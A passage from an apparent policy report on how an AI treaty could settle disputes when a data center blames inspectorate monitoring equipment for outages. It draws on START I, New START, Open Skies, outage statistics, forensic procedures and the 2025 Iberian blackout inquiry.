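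The monitors' offices, living quarters and papers were also off limits to the host, but host officials could enter the operations center, which received and stored the monitoring data, with an escort from the monitoring team. After a data center outage, a similar right might let the operator's engineers see what a meter had displayed, but not take the monitors' papers.

Each month, the monitoring team gave the host a written report, the host could add comments, and both sides signed it. According to the US commentary, reports had to contain facts, not conclusions, partly because the United States thought that governments rather than monitors in the field should judge compliance. A data center report written under this rule could record that a meter lost its signal at 2:14 a.m. and that a breaker was open at 2:20, but not what caused the outage. Monitors and escorts who disagreed about the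 cause could still sign the same list of times and readings, which would give investigators an agreed starting point.

### How a host could impound equipment

Paragraph 8 of Annex 7 is the closest thing in START I to a procedure for equipment that the host blames for a problem. It applied when the host examined cargo and at any time while the equipment was being installed, operated or maintained.

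1. An escort concluded that an item could perform, or was performing, functions unconnected with monitoring.
2. The escort impounded the item on the spot and explained the reasons to the leader of the monitoring team.
3. The team leader could explain why monitoring required the item.
4. If the escort still disagreed, the two recorded their views in a joint document, and each kept a copy.
5. The monitors could not install the item, or had to stop using it if it was already in place.
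6. The item went into joint custody, so that neither side could reach it without the other being present.
7. The two governments could take up the disagreement through diplomatic channels, in the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, or in some other way they agreed on. The commission was a standing body in which both governments discussed how the treaty was working.
8. The item then left the country, unless the host decided otherwise.

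This procedure deals well with suspicion. A host that thinks a camera contains a listening device does not have to leave it running while diplomats argue. The inspecting country knows the host cannot secretly open the camera or plant something inside it. The joint document also makes it harder for either side to change its account later.

Paragraph 8 is less suited to an outage, because the escort can object only to what the item can do besides monitoring. In the invented case, the operator blames a power meter. If the meter contains a hidden radio, paragraph 8 clearly applies. If it overheated because of a bad joint, it has no extra function, and the host would have to argue that tripping a breaker counts as an extra function. Section XVI forbids the host to interfere with installed equipment and makes no exception for danger. A host with a smoking meter would have to ask the monitors to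 turn it off, or turn it off itself and justify the breach afterwards. An AI treaty could avoid this by allowing the host to disconnect equipment that endangers the site, although no source proposes such a rule.

Paragraph 8 also does not require anyone to establish what happened. The joint document records two opinions, and neither side has to test the item. The paragraph names no arbitrator and sets no deadline, so if the two governments cannot agree, the dispute can stay open indefinitely. Sending the item abroad would make an investigation harder, because the main evidence would go back to the country whose equipment was suspected. After an outage, it would make more sense to keep the item in joint custody until investigators had finished with it.

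Paragraph 8 does not provide for any payment, either to the host for its loss if its suspicion proves correct or to the inspecting country for the gap in its monitoring if the suspicion proves baseless.

A host could easily abuse the procedure. The escort only has to conclude, without presenting evidence, that a device "can perform" functions other than monitoring, and almost any device with a processor can. A government that wanted to avoid monitoring for a month could impound an important sensor and prolong the discussions about it.

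Some features of START I made the loss of monitoring equipment less damaging. The inspecting country could keep supplies in a storage building of up to 500 square meters, so the monitors might have a spare that the host had already cleared. Without one, a replacement sent by cargo plane would take at least 20 days, because the inspecting country had to give that much notice of the flight. While waiting for a replacement, the monitors could watch the gate themselves. Losing a sensor in a data center would leave a more serious gap, because an inspector cannot tell what a rack of accelerators is computing by looking at it.

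Each country also hosted the other's monitoring equipment. Soviet officials who impounded American cameras at Votkinsk without good reason could expect American officials to impound Soviet equipment at Promontory. This restraint would be weaker under an AI treaty if most of the monitored data centers were in a few countries.

The Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission could change technical details of the protocol without formally amending the treaty, if the changes did not affect substantive rights or obligations. For example, it agreed on the lists of radiation detectors and on how to repack cargo. A similar commission could approve a redesigned meter after engineers found a flaw in the old one. It would be less suited to deciding who should pay for the damage, because each government would have a stake in the claim it was judging.

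### New START's lighter rules

START I expired on December 5, 2009, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*. Its successor, New START, took effect in 2011. It provided for inspections but not for permanent monitoring at missile plants, so the rules in its *Annex on Inspection Activities* mostly concern portable equipment, such as measuring tapes, seals and neutron detectors.

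New START also let the host impound an item that it believed could perform functions unconnected with inspection. The item stayed in storage at the point of entry, where it could be accessed only with representatives of both sides present, and the inspectors took it when they left. The two governments were to resolve any questions in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, New START's equivalent of the earlier commission, or by other agreed means. The impoundment paragraph omits START I's exchange of explanations and joint document, and it does not provide for testing the item or paying for a loss.

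The annex has a more useful rule on replacing equipment. An identical replacement needed only a list sent with the inspection notice. A replacement with the same purpose and characteristics needed agreement through diplomatic channels, and one that differed in either respect had to go to the commission. Under a similar rule for data centers, the operator could quickly swap a burnt-out meter for the same model. A redesigned meter would take longer, and the site might have to choose between keeping a known defect and having no monitoring. An AI treaty could set a faster procedure for correcting proven safety defects.

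New START also had the host supply some of the instruments. The host provided the cameras, which it had to keep in working order, and the satellite receivers that inspectors used to confirm the location of missile silos. To check a receiver, the two sides could take it to a reference point whose coordinates they had already exchanged. The reading had to be within 12 seconds of those coordinates in latitude and longitude, or about 370 meters from north to south.

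Data center operators could likewise supply their own power meters, which the inspectorate would check against a known electrical load. An operator whose own meter failed would have little basis for a claim against the inspectorate. However, a dishonest operator could supply a meter that read correctly only during the test.

New START expired on February 5, 2026, and nothing has replaced it (Tuổi Trẻ, *Nga cảnh báo thế giới bước vào thời kỳ nguy hiểm*, 2026). Russia had already halted inspections in 2022. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026), a podcast recorded just after the treaty ended, describes a reported informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months. Russia proposed keeping the warhead limits for another year but says Washington did not respond. On October 20, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov called for urgent talks.

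*Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Presidents Trump, Putin and Xi agreed in Shenzhen in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks. Such an agreement does not restore the inspections or the commission. To avoid a gap like the one the expiry exposed, an AI treaty could keep its claims procedure in force after the treaty ends. Otherwise, the body responsible for a host's unresolved claim might no longer exist.

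### The liability article in the Open Skies Treaty

The INF Treaty, START I and New START have no article on liability in their main text. A host whose plant was damaged would have had to rely on general international law, which requires a state that breaches an obligation to make reparation for the harm. However, an accident with approved equipment may not breach any obligation.

The Open Skies Treaty, which a group of mostly European and North American states signed in 1992, does have a liability article. The treaty allows its parties to fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. Article XII requires a state to pay compensation, in accordance with international law, for damage it causes to other parties, or to their people, companies or property, while carrying out the treaty. The difference may reflect the risk, since an aircraft can crash into a house, whereas a camera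 outside a factory fence is unlikely to hurt anyone.

Article XII of the Open Skies Treaty is the better model for an AI treaty because data center equipment could also damage private property. It mentions companies, so an operator's losses clearly count, whereas the IAEA's standard agreement leaves this to interpretation. But it has the same weaknesses as that agreement, with no separate fault standard and no cap on compensation. It also does not settle whether a lost day of computing is "damage". The United States left the Open Skies Treaty in 2020 and Russia left in 2021, but it remains in force among the other parties.

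### The threat reduction dispute

A host can also give up its claims in advance. Under the Cooperative Threat Reduction program, the United States paid to help Russia secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. In a 1992 agreement, Russia promised not to sue the United States or its contractors over damage from the work, except for claims under contracts, and to protect them if others sued. If a careless American contractor damaged a Russian facility, Russia would generally bear the loss.

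The two countries then argued about whether the same protection should apply to the disposal of plutonium from weapons. They signed an agreement in 2000 to dispose of 34 metric tons each, but left liability for later. The United States wanted broad protection like that of 1992, and Russia wanted an exception for deliberate acts. A host country has little reason to pay for sabotage, but such an exception gives it a reason to call an accident deliberate, and its own courts might agree.

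In 2003, Russia and a group of mostly European countries reached a compromise for a separate nuclear cleanup program. Russia gave up its claims, except those against individuals who intended to cause injury or damage. The United States signed the main agreement but not the protocol containing this rule. It signed its own liability protocol with Russia for the plutonium program in September 2006, six years after the plutonium agreement.

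Parties to an AI treaty would probably find a full hold-harmless clause harder to accept than Russia did, because Russia received money and equipment in return, while a party hosting monitoring equipment would receive only the right to monitor others. An exception for deliberate acts by individuals would also achieve little if inspectors had the immunity that START I gave its monitors, because the data center operator could not sue a saboteur even after identifying them.

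### Monitors on uranium blending lines

American equipment came closer to a working industrial process under a 1993 agreement on uranium from Russian weapons. Russia diluted the uranium for use in power stations, and the United States bought it. From 1999, American instruments at Russian plants monitored the pipes where highly enriched uranium gas mixed with the gas that diluted it. They measured the gas's flow and enrichment from outside the pipes.

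One of these instruments could in principle fail without stopping the work, as a clamp-on power meter could. The United States would then lose only data, and Russia would have little to claim compensation for.

Russia also had a financial reason to keep the lines running, because it was paid for the uranium it delivered and a staged breakdown would have delayed payment. A data center operator that expected full compensation for every outage blamed on a treaty meter would have much less to lose from a staged outage.

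## Measuring whether outages increased after installation

Data centers without monitoring equipment also have outages, so an outage soon after an inspectorate installs a meter may be a coincidence, even though it will look suspicious. Counting outages before and after installation can show whether they became more frequent. No source proposes such a test for an AI treaty, but one could be based on ordinary statistics and the way operators already track failures.

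### How often data centers fail

The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, surveys operators every year. Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) report in *Global Data Center Survey 2026* that 47% of respondents' organizations had an outage with some impact in the past three years, down from 74% in 2020. If outages arrive at a steady rate, that is about a 10% chance in any six months. An inspectorate that fitted harmless equipment at 100 such organizations could therefore expect about ten of them to have an outage within six months. The chance for a single site would be lower, because some organizations run several.

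Of the 85 operators who answered the question, 56% said power was the main cause of their most recent outage. Donnellan and colleagues advise caution about such figures, because a disturbance in the outside supply may expose a weakness in the backup system, which makes the cause hard to isolate. In a separate report, *Annual outage analysis 2026*, Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk (2026) write that the failures of AI training sites are "not yet well understood" and that these sites may have more outages than others. The hypothetical data center had three outages a year before installation, far above the survey average, but nobody can yet tell whether that would be unusual for an AI site.

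Smaller failures are much more common. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a training job at Meta on about 32,000 accelerators that had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. At that rate, the invented site, with eight accelerators per server, would have about six interruptions a day, compared with ten at the older Llama 3 rate. Hardware caused 78% of the interruptions in the training job. Faulty accelerator memory was the largest cause, at 23%, while network switches and cables caused 5%, and cooling caused 2 of nearly 700.

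Even when individual parts are reliable, a site with enough of them will have frequent failures. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication between accelerators, estimates that a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would probably have its first failure within half an hour, even if each network link lasted five years on average. By the same arithmetic, adding a network tap with the same average life to each of the invented site's 20,000 accelerators would cause about 11 more failures a day. If each failure interrupted work, the taps would cause more interruptions than everything else at the site combined.

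One site's failure rate is not a reliable baseline for another. Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, studied two Meta clusters built to the same design and found 6.5 failures per 1,000 server-days in one and 2.3 in the other. The inspectorate and the operator would therefore need a baseline from the monitored site.

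### What to agree before installation

The two sides first need a shared definition of an outage. Uptime's five-step severity scale, which Donnellan and colleagues use, runs from "negligible" to "severe", but it depends on judgments about reputation and customer losses that a claimant could exaggerate. A treaty could instead use measurable thresholds, such as a tenth of the accelerators losing power, cooling or network for 15 minutes. It would also need a rule for counting repeated failures. Kokolis and colleagues describe a job on 1,024 accelerators that failed and then restarted 35 times, which one side could count as one event and the other as 35.

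Both sides would sign a baseline log of past outages, with the time, extent and suspected cause of each. The inspectorate would not have witnessed these outages, so it would need to check the log against records that are harder to alter, such as breaker logs, the power company's data and refunds to customers. After installation, they could sign new entries every month, much as START I required a monitoring team and its host to sign a monthly report.

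An acceptance test would show whether the site works properly with the equipment in place. Supercomputer centers already run such tests on new machines. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility required its Polaris supercomputer to achieve 95% availability, 90% utilization and 24 hours without a job failure caused by the system. Oak Ridge National Laboratory tested Summit's hardware, functions, performance and stability in successive stages, each with conditions for starting and finishing. A data center could run the same test before and after installation so both sides could compare the results.

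A short test would catch a badly wired meter but not one that fails occasionally. If outages really had risen to four in six months, the invented site would have a 98% chance of completing a 24-hour test without one, and about a 52% chance of completing a month-long test. The test should also cover the whole site. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a storage bottleneck that appeared on 60 servers but not in earlier tests on two to four.

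The inspectorate could install the equipment in half the halls, chosen at random, and leave the rest until later, which would give investigators a comparison at the same site. If the equipment were harmless and the two halves were alike, each outage would be equally likely to start in either half. The chance that four outages would all start in the monitored half would then be 1 in 16, or about 6%, and calculating it does not require the baseline log. The halves might differ, however, because faults can be concentrated in a few servers. In the cluster that Lablup studied, operators withheld faulty or slow servers from jobs, and 3 of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of those exclusions. Investigators could use each hall's history to check whether one half already had most of the problems before installation.

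Staging leaves some halls unmonitored for a time, though cameras and seals could cover them. Staging would not work for a gateway that carries all of a site's outside traffic, because every hall would depend on it from the first day.

The last requirement is a record of other changes, such as new servers, software updates and electrical work. In *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain that when a job fails just after engineers change its code, it is hard to tell whether the code or the infrastructure caused the failure. They traced 62 memory-access failures with the same symptom in large jobs and found that 41 came from user code and 21 from infrastructure. At Meta, a bug in the storage drives' firmware caused a growing number of the interruptions that Salpekar and colleagues counted. If a similar bug appeared in the month an inspectorate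 installed its meters, the operator might blame the meters unless the record showed the firmware update.

### Working through the invented example

The invented data center's baseline of 6 outages in 24 months predicts 1.5 in the six months after installation. The site had 4.

The next step is to calculate how likely four or more outages would be by luck alone. If outages happen independently and at a steady average rate, their count follows a Poisson distribution. With an average of 1.5, the chance of exactly *k* outages is e^(−1.5) × 1.5^*k* / *k*!, which is about 22% for none, 33% for one, 25% for two and 13% for three. Before rounding, these add up to 93.4%, leaving a 6.6% chance of four or more.

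That calculation treats the baseline rate as known exactly, but it rests on only six outages, and the site might have had unusually few in those two years by chance. A binomial test allows for this by considering all ten outages together. The six months after installation are one fifth of the 30 months, so if the equipment made no difference, each outage had a 20% chance of falling in that period. The chance of four or more of the ten falling there is about 12%.

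A longer log would help a little. Five years of records at the same rate would give a result of about 9%, although much of the hardware from five years ago might be gone.

Each percentage is the chance of seeing so many outages if the equipment is harmless, not the chance that it is harmless. How much weight the result deserves also depends on what the device could plausibly do. A 6.6% result would add to an existing reason to suspect a meter wired into the power supply. If the device were a camera, bad luck would remain the better explanation.

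The probability of causation estimates the share of the outages that the equipment caused. The site had 4 outages, and 1.5 would have been expected without the equipment, so the excess is 2.5. Dividing the excess by the total gives 2.5 / 4, or 62.5%. If the equipment caused the whole excess, there is a 62.5% chance that it caused an outage picked at random from the four. A tribunal would have to decide whether that probability meets its standard of proof, or it might award compensation in proportion to the probability.

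With so few outages, the estimate is very uncertain. A standard 95% confidence interval for the outage rate after installation ranges from about half the earlier rate to 11 times that rate. The corresponding probability of causation ranges from zero to about 91%.

The figure also cannot show what caused a particular outage. The nine-hour failure might have begun in a cooling pump far from the meter, in which case the equipment probably did not cause it, whatever the average for the group. Or the meter might have visibly burned out, which would suggest that it was the cause. If a meter tripped a worn breaker that would have failed a month later anyway, it caused an outage without adding to the total.

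### How the comparison can mislead

An operator that wanted compensation could hide some of its earlier outages to make the increase after installation look sharper. Overstating the number of earlier outages would make the increase look smaller. An operator planning to fake hardware failures to send hidden signals out of the site, as Cankaya and colleagues fear, might do this so that the fake failures looked ordinary. The table shows how much the result depends on the log for a site with four outages after installation.

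| Outages in the 24-month log | Expected in six months | Chance of four or more if the equipment is harmless | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (half of them hidden) | 0.75 | 0.7% | 81% |
| 6 (the true number) | 1.5 | 6.6% | 62.5% |
| 12 (padded to double) | 3 | 35% | 25% |

A log may also be incomplete even when it is kept honestly. Kokolis and colleagues found that the recorded failure rate tended to rise when engineers added a new health check, because the check caught problems that had probably existed before. Treaty sensors could likewise raise the recorded outage rate by detecting problems that earlier instruments missed. To avoid this, both sides would have to keep counting outages with the instruments used for the baseline.

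Electronics usually fail more often early in life, because of hidden defects, and again as parts wear out, according to *Radiation Risks and Mitigation in Electronic Systems* (2016). Oak Ridge's Frontier supercomputer had hardware failures every day during testing, DatacenterDynamics reported in *Frontier supercomputer suffering daily hardware failures during testing*. If an operator adds new servers at the same time as the treaty meters, the servers' early failures may be wrongly attributed to the meters. A baseline from a data center's first months could hide damage that the meters do later, because the baseline failure count would already be high. The treaty equipment will also have early failures, which the inspectorate could reduce by running each device under load before shipping it.

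A change in workload can have a similar effect. Heavy training can bring out defects in weak hardware that passed its factory tests, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of faulty accelerators. Kokolis and colleagues think a heavier workload may explain why one of their two clusters failed more often. Failures can also increase faster than the number of accelerators. If the rate Salpekar and colleagues measured on 32,000 accelerators rose in proportion to size, 100,000 would have a failure about every 50 minutes, but the researchers report one every 18 minutes. An operator that expanded a site after installation therefore could not simply scale up its old baseline in proportion to the site's size.

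These shifts also undermine the Poisson calculation's assumption of a steady rate. In one cluster that Kokolis and colleagues studied, the failure rate ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 per 1,000 server-days over 11 months. Suppose the invented site alternated between periods with half its usual outage rate and periods with 1.5 times the usual rate. The chance of four or more outages in six months would then be about 10% instead of 6.6%, even if the baseline were known exactly.

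An operator that can file a claim at any time could also wait for a bad six months, which will eventually come. Fixed review dates, such as six and twelve months after installation, would prevent this, but they would not stop a host from staging outages, which the calculation counts the same way as real ones. With two real outages, the probability of causation would be 25%. Adding two staged outages would raise it to 62.5%.

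### Combining data from many sites

Pooling records from many sites can reveal an increase too small to detect at one. Suppose 20 data centers have the same meter and the same baseline as the invented site. Together they had 120 outages in the 24 months before installation, so if the meters are harmless, they should average 30 in the next six months. If they have 45, the binomial test gives about a 1.5% chance of seeing at least that many with harmless meters. The probability of causation is 15/45, or one third. At a single site, the same 50% increase would raise the average from 1.5 outages to 2.25, which is too small a change to detect.

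Pooling also guards against selective reporting. If the meters at all 20 sites were harmless, there would still be a 74% chance that at least one site had four or more outages in six months. A tribunal that heard only from that site would see a suspicious cluster. The treaty should therefore require every site to report its count, including sites that had no outages and made no claim.

The sites must be similar enough to compare. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (2023) examines more than 30,000 GPUs from the Titan supercomputer and warns that combining the old and new batches would be misleading. For treaty equipment, analysts could group sites by the meter's design and software version, then compare each site with its own baseline before combining the results.

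Operators may not want rivals to know how often their data centers fail. Uptime already runs a database in which members share incident details under a nondisclosure agreement, and Donnellan and colleagues rate it more accurate than surveys and press reports. A treaty body could collect the dates and types of outages on similar terms and publish only the totals.

Counting small failures could give an answer sooner. At the rates that Salpekar and colleagues report, the hypothetical site would have roughly 55 interruptions from switches and cables in six months. If there were about 83 in the six months after network taps were installed, the probability of a rise that large happening by chance would be below one in a thousand, assuming a steady rate. The two sides would have to agree before installation on which category of failure to count, so that neither could pick one to suit its case.

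A normal outage count pooled across sites would make a design flaw less likely, but the equipment could still be at fault at a site with an unusual number of outages. That site might have a defective meter, a loose terminal or an old fault of its own, and only examining the failed unit and its surroundings could show which.

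## Investigating the physical cause of an outage

To find out whether a treaty meter caused an outage, investigators need the meter, the parts around it and records from both sides. This evidence can disappear quickly because engineers replace damaged parts to get the site running and many devices overwrite their oldest logs. No source proposes a procedure for such an investigation under an AI treaty. The procedure below combines ordinary fault-finding with custody and sampling rules from earlier treaties.

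### The first day

The operator would first notify the inspectorate, through the host state, within a fixed time, and 24 hours would be a reasonable limit. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that, after the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, a European expert panel recommended that grid companies be able to deliver standardized forensic data within the same period. The notice would give the time and extent of the outage but would not have to name a cause, because an operator that named one on the first day would have a reason to defend that choice later.

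Both sides would then copy their logs and stop their devices from overwriting them. The operator's logs would cover breakers, backup batteries, cooling, network switches and door locks. The inspectorate's logs would cover the meter's readings and any commands the meter had received.

Before anyone restarts a device, investigators should compare its clock with a common time source and record the difference. Suppose the breaker's log shows that it opened at 2:07:05 a.m., the meter's log shows a fault at 2:07:30, and the meter's clock is 40 seconds fast. The fault happened at 2:06:50, before the breaker opened, although the uncorrected logs show it happening afterwards. The meter may therefore have caused the outage. Electrical faults can spread in thousandths of a second, so a correction made later may be too coarse to show which event came first. It would be safer to keep all the clocks synchronized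 from the day of installation.

Next, both sides would photograph the seals, terminals and cables and compare them with photos taken when the equipment was installed. Repairs to that cabinet would have to wait unless someone was in danger. If no inspector was nearby, one could watch by video. The rest of the site could restart in the meantime if the meter had a bypass switch.

Engineers would then isolate the suspect unit by disconnecting it from the site's power or network while keeping its own electronics running. Some memory loses its contents when the power goes off, and a tamper-proof enclosure may erase its keys when someone opens it. A small battery inside the unit and an external port for reading its memory would avoid most of these losses. If the unit were on fire, engineers would have to cut all power and accept the loss. Investigators may be unable to check either side's account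 if memory is missing, as the IAEA found with a camera at Karaj in Iran.

### Testing the suspect unit

The meter would leave the site in a container with a seal from each side and stay in joint custody until testing ended, whereas impounded equipment under START I normally went back to its owner. The operator's breaker and cables should go into the same store as the meter, because either could have caused the outage.

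Investigators would compare the failed meter with a sealed reference meter from the same batch. When a batch arrived, the two sides would pick several meters at random, seal them and store them in joint custody. After an outage, investigators could X-ray both meters, compare their circuit boards and check that their firmware (the software built into the device) matched. An extra component or altered firmware in the failed meter would suggest that someone had tampered with it after delivery. If the two meters matched and the reference meter failed under the same load, the design would probably be at fault.

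Comparing the failed meter with a reference unit would not reveal a hidden function that the manufacturer had built into the whole batch, because both would contain it. The reference unit would also have been kept in storage, so it could not show how heat and vibration had aged the failed meter in the data center.

Investigators would next try to reproduce the fault by connecting reference units to the same type of breaker and running them at the load and temperature recorded before the outage. They would leave destructive tests on the failed unit until last and carry them out with both sides present.

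A rare fault may not appear when a reference unit is tested. If a meter fails on average once every 1,000 hours, a 100-hour test of one unit has about a 10% chance of catching the fault (1 − e^(−0.1)). Testing 20 units for 100 hours each raises the chance to about 86% (1 − e^(−2)). Useful tests would therefore require many more than two or three reference units.

The investigators would finish by writing a report with the corrected timeline, the test results and the explanations they still considered possible. Any expert who disagreed could attach a dissent. The report would cover only the physical cause, so that an engineer could agree that a terminal was loose without agreeing that a particular government owed money for it.

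### Five explanations and their traces

Each possible cause of an outage should leave certain traces, and other traces would count against it. The entries in the table are inferred from how the equipment would work.

| Explanation | Traces to expect | Traces that count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Defect in the monitoring equipment | Damage that began inside the unit; reference units that fail the same test; similar failures at other sites | Power or cooling failed elsewhere before the unit showed any fault |
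| Installation error | A loose or scorched terminal; a wrong cable or setting visible in the installation photographs | A correct connection, still undisturbed since a signed test |
| Site fault | Earlier alarms from the operator's equipment; failures in halls without treaty equipment | Failures only on circuits behind the unit; site equipment that passes its tests |
| Third-party tampering | A broken or substituted seal; altered firmware; an unexplained visit or login | Intact seals, matching firmware and complete access records |
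| Staged failure | Work saved or moved just beforehand; backup systems switched off; a manual command to a breaker | Heavy losses that the operator could easily have avoided; damage that began where its staff had no access |

Staged failures are the hardest to identify because an operator can deliberately cause a real fault. A terminal loosened on purpose leaves the same scorch mark as one left loose by mistake. Investigators would have to look for signs of preparation, most of which would be in the operator's own records.

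### Applying the table to the nine-hour outage

Suppose the investigators of the invented nine-hour outage find the following:

- The terminal that connects the treaty power meter to the supply cable is scorched, but the inside of the meter is clean.
- The meter's seals are intact and its firmware matches the reference units.
- Three reference units run at full load for a week without overheating.
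- The power company's records show a steady supply.
- An automatic switch that should have moved the site to a backup supply did not operate.

The scorched terminal makes an installation error the leading explanation for how the outage began. A photograph from installation day would show whether the cable was in the right place, but not how tight the terminal was, so the investigators would need a signed record of the torque the installer applied. They would also check whether anyone had worked in the cabinet after the installation.

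The clean interior and the successful tests suggest that the meter was not defective, though the tests are limited evidence. Running three units for a week provides 504 hours of testing, which has only about a 40% chance of catching a fault that occurs on average once every 1,000 hours. The intact seals and matching firmware make tampering inside the meter unlikely, but the terminal is outside the seals, so anyone who could open the cabinet could have loosened it.

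The backup switch is the operator's equipment, and it may be why the outage lasted nine hours instead of a few minutes. If so, the outage had two physical causes, and neither side could truthfully blame it entirely on the other's equipment.

The operator could also have staged the outage by loosening the terminal and disabling the switch. It lost an hour of unsaved computation, which someone planning an outage could have avoided by saving the work first, but might have accepted to look innocent. If the site normally saved its work every hour, losing up to an hour would be ordinary, but if it normally saved every ten minutes, investigators would want to know why it had stopped. The workload log shows how often the site saved its work, but the operator does not want to hand it over.

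### What each side wants to keep secret

A workload log could reveal which models a company is training, for which customers and with how much computing power. The inspectorate has its own reasons for secrecy, since a host might learn from the meter's firmware what the meter fails to detect, and could use its secret keys to forge readings. Either side could also use secrecy to hide its own mistake.

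Committing to logs as they are written would make them harder to rewrite without detection after an outage. Every second, the operator would compute a cryptographic hash of its new log entries and send the hash to a device that the inspectorate controls. The inspectorate could not reconstruct the entries from the hash. If the operator later disclosed ten minutes of the log, investigators could hash those entries again and compare the results with the hashes already sent, since any change to the entries would produce a different hash.

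A common type of hash is 32 bytes long, so one per second would take up less than 3 megabytes a day. The inspectorate could guess a short entry such as "breaker open", hash it and look for a match. The operator can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it, and disclosing the number only with the entry.

A matching hash shows that a log entry hasn't changed since its hash was sent, but not that the entry was true. An operator planning an outage could write false entries in real time. It could also disclose only the minutes that helped its case, so the inspectorate or a neutral investigator should choose which period to disclose. The hash covering the last second before a power failure might never be sent, which is another reason to compare the log with breaker records and the power company's data.

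The inspectorate could make a similar commitment by giving the host a hash of each meter's firmware at installation. If every meter had its own secret key, the inspectorate could revoke the failed meter's key after the outage without weakening the security of the others.

A neutral laboratory could examine the full log and the firmware without showing either side's material to the other. It would answer only questions that both sides had agreed on, such as whether the operator moved any jobs in the six hours before the outage, or whether the firmware could have overloaded the circuit. But it would be hard to find a laboratory that understands advanced data centers and has no close ties to a rival government or company. Its staff would also learn secrets that they could sell or leak.

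Paragraphs 52 to 58 of Part II of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex offer a model for sharing physical evidence. Staff of the inspected state or plant take samples at the inspectors' request, while the inspectors watch. The inspectors can take the samples themselves if both sides agreed in advance. Analysis takes place on site where possible, and the state may keep part of every sample or take a duplicate. If samples go elsewhere, at least two laboratories designated by the OPCW must analyze them, and the final inspection report must describe the equipment and methods the laboratories used.

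Giving each laboratory its own copy would work well for a meter's memory, because the copies are identical. Investigators could also divide coolant, dust and burnt insulation among the laboratories. The laboratories would have to take turns examining the meter itself, completing X-rays and electrical measurements before anyone cut it open.

In the chemical weapons model, the OPCW's Director-General selects the laboratories. That would need to change for a damage claim, because the inspectorate would be a party to the dispute. Each side could instead choose one laboratory from a list agreed before any outage.

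### The inquiry into the Iberian blackout

Evidence about an outage can be hard to collect even without a foreign inspectorate, as a recent and much larger outage shows. Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 p.m. on April 28, 2025. The blackout affected more than 50 million people, some for as long as 16 hours.

Two weeks after the blackout of 28 April 2025, ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up an expert panel under a European Union regulation. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, the panel met 16 times and eventually had 49 members from grid operators, regional coordination centers and regulators. Its two leaders came from grid operators in Austria and Hungary, which the blackout had not affected.

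The panel also included a representative of Red Eléctrica, which runs Spain's grid. The Sun Malaysia reported that Spanish electricity companies criticized this. Damian Cortinas, who chairs ENTSO-E's board, replied that the panel needed the operators' expertise and was broad enough to keep any one of them from having undue influence. An AI treaty would face a similar problem, because the engineers who best understood a suspect meter would probably work for the inspectorate or the manufacturer.

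#### Collecting the data

The grid operators supplied data quickly. Red Eléctrica (2025) said that by May 1 it had delivered everything the Spanish government's own investigating committee had requested. The Portuguese and French grid operators also sent the panel their data on time, according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026).

Local distribution companies and power plant owners in Spain were slower to provide data. In a letter to the Spanish energy minister, *Data Collection for the investigation of the 28 April 2025 Iberian Blackout* (2025), ENTSO-E wrote that these companies were reluctant to share it, citing legal duties of confidentiality. ENTSO-E asked for the minister's help and promised to keep the data strictly confidential and use it only for the investigation. By mid-July all parties had provided data, although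 the panel was still checking whether it was complete (ENTSO-E, 2025).

The Portuguese news agency Lusa (2025) reported that collecting the data took five months and about 150 formal requests. The panel and its supporting experts worked from more than 300 gigabytes of records, according to Heise's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations*.

WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the investigating panel as saying it could not establish why some generators had disconnected before the blackout. The owners said they had no fault recordings. The panel also had trouble putting events in order because some records were "not … time-synchronised with sufficient accuracy". This is a strong argument for data centers to specify which logs to keep and synchronize their clocks before anything fails.

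Independent measurements helped fill some of the gaps. The panel counted about 930 megawatts of wind and solar power lost in one group of disconnections, but the change in grid frequency implied a loss of more than 1,100 megawatts, according to ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025). Investigators at a data center could similarly use the power company's readings to check whether the operator had reported every server that shut down.

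#### What the panel found

The panel published its factual report on October 3, 2025, a little over five months after the blackout. It met the legal deadline of October 28 (Insurance Journal, 2025) but published later than it had hoped. The report covered the sequence of events but not the causes or recommendations, which came in the final report on March 20, 2026, almost 11 months after the blackout.

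The panel concluded that excessive voltage had caused power plants to disconnect, which pushed the voltage higher and caused more to disconnect. In the half hour before the blackout, the grid had two episodes of oscillation, in which power and voltage swung back and forth. Operators calmed them by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, but these measures raised the voltage. Many renewable plants then reduced their output. Because their settings tied the amount of reactive power they absorbed to their output, they also absorbed less of it. Absorbing reactive power helps hold voltage down, so the voltage rose further.

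At 12:32:57 p.m., a transformer near Granada disconnected 355 megawatts of generation. Two more groups of disconnections followed about 20 seconds later. In about 78 seconds, Spain lost more than 2.5 gigawatts. Automatic defenses designed mainly for power shortages could not stop the collapse.

The panel used simulations to test what might have prevented the cascade. According to Power Magazine, larger reserves for controlling voltage could have stopped it, but more heavy spinning generators would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe's grid. Investigators could similarly test whether a data center outage would still have happened if the terminal had been tightened, and whether it would still have lasted nine hours if the backup switch had worked.

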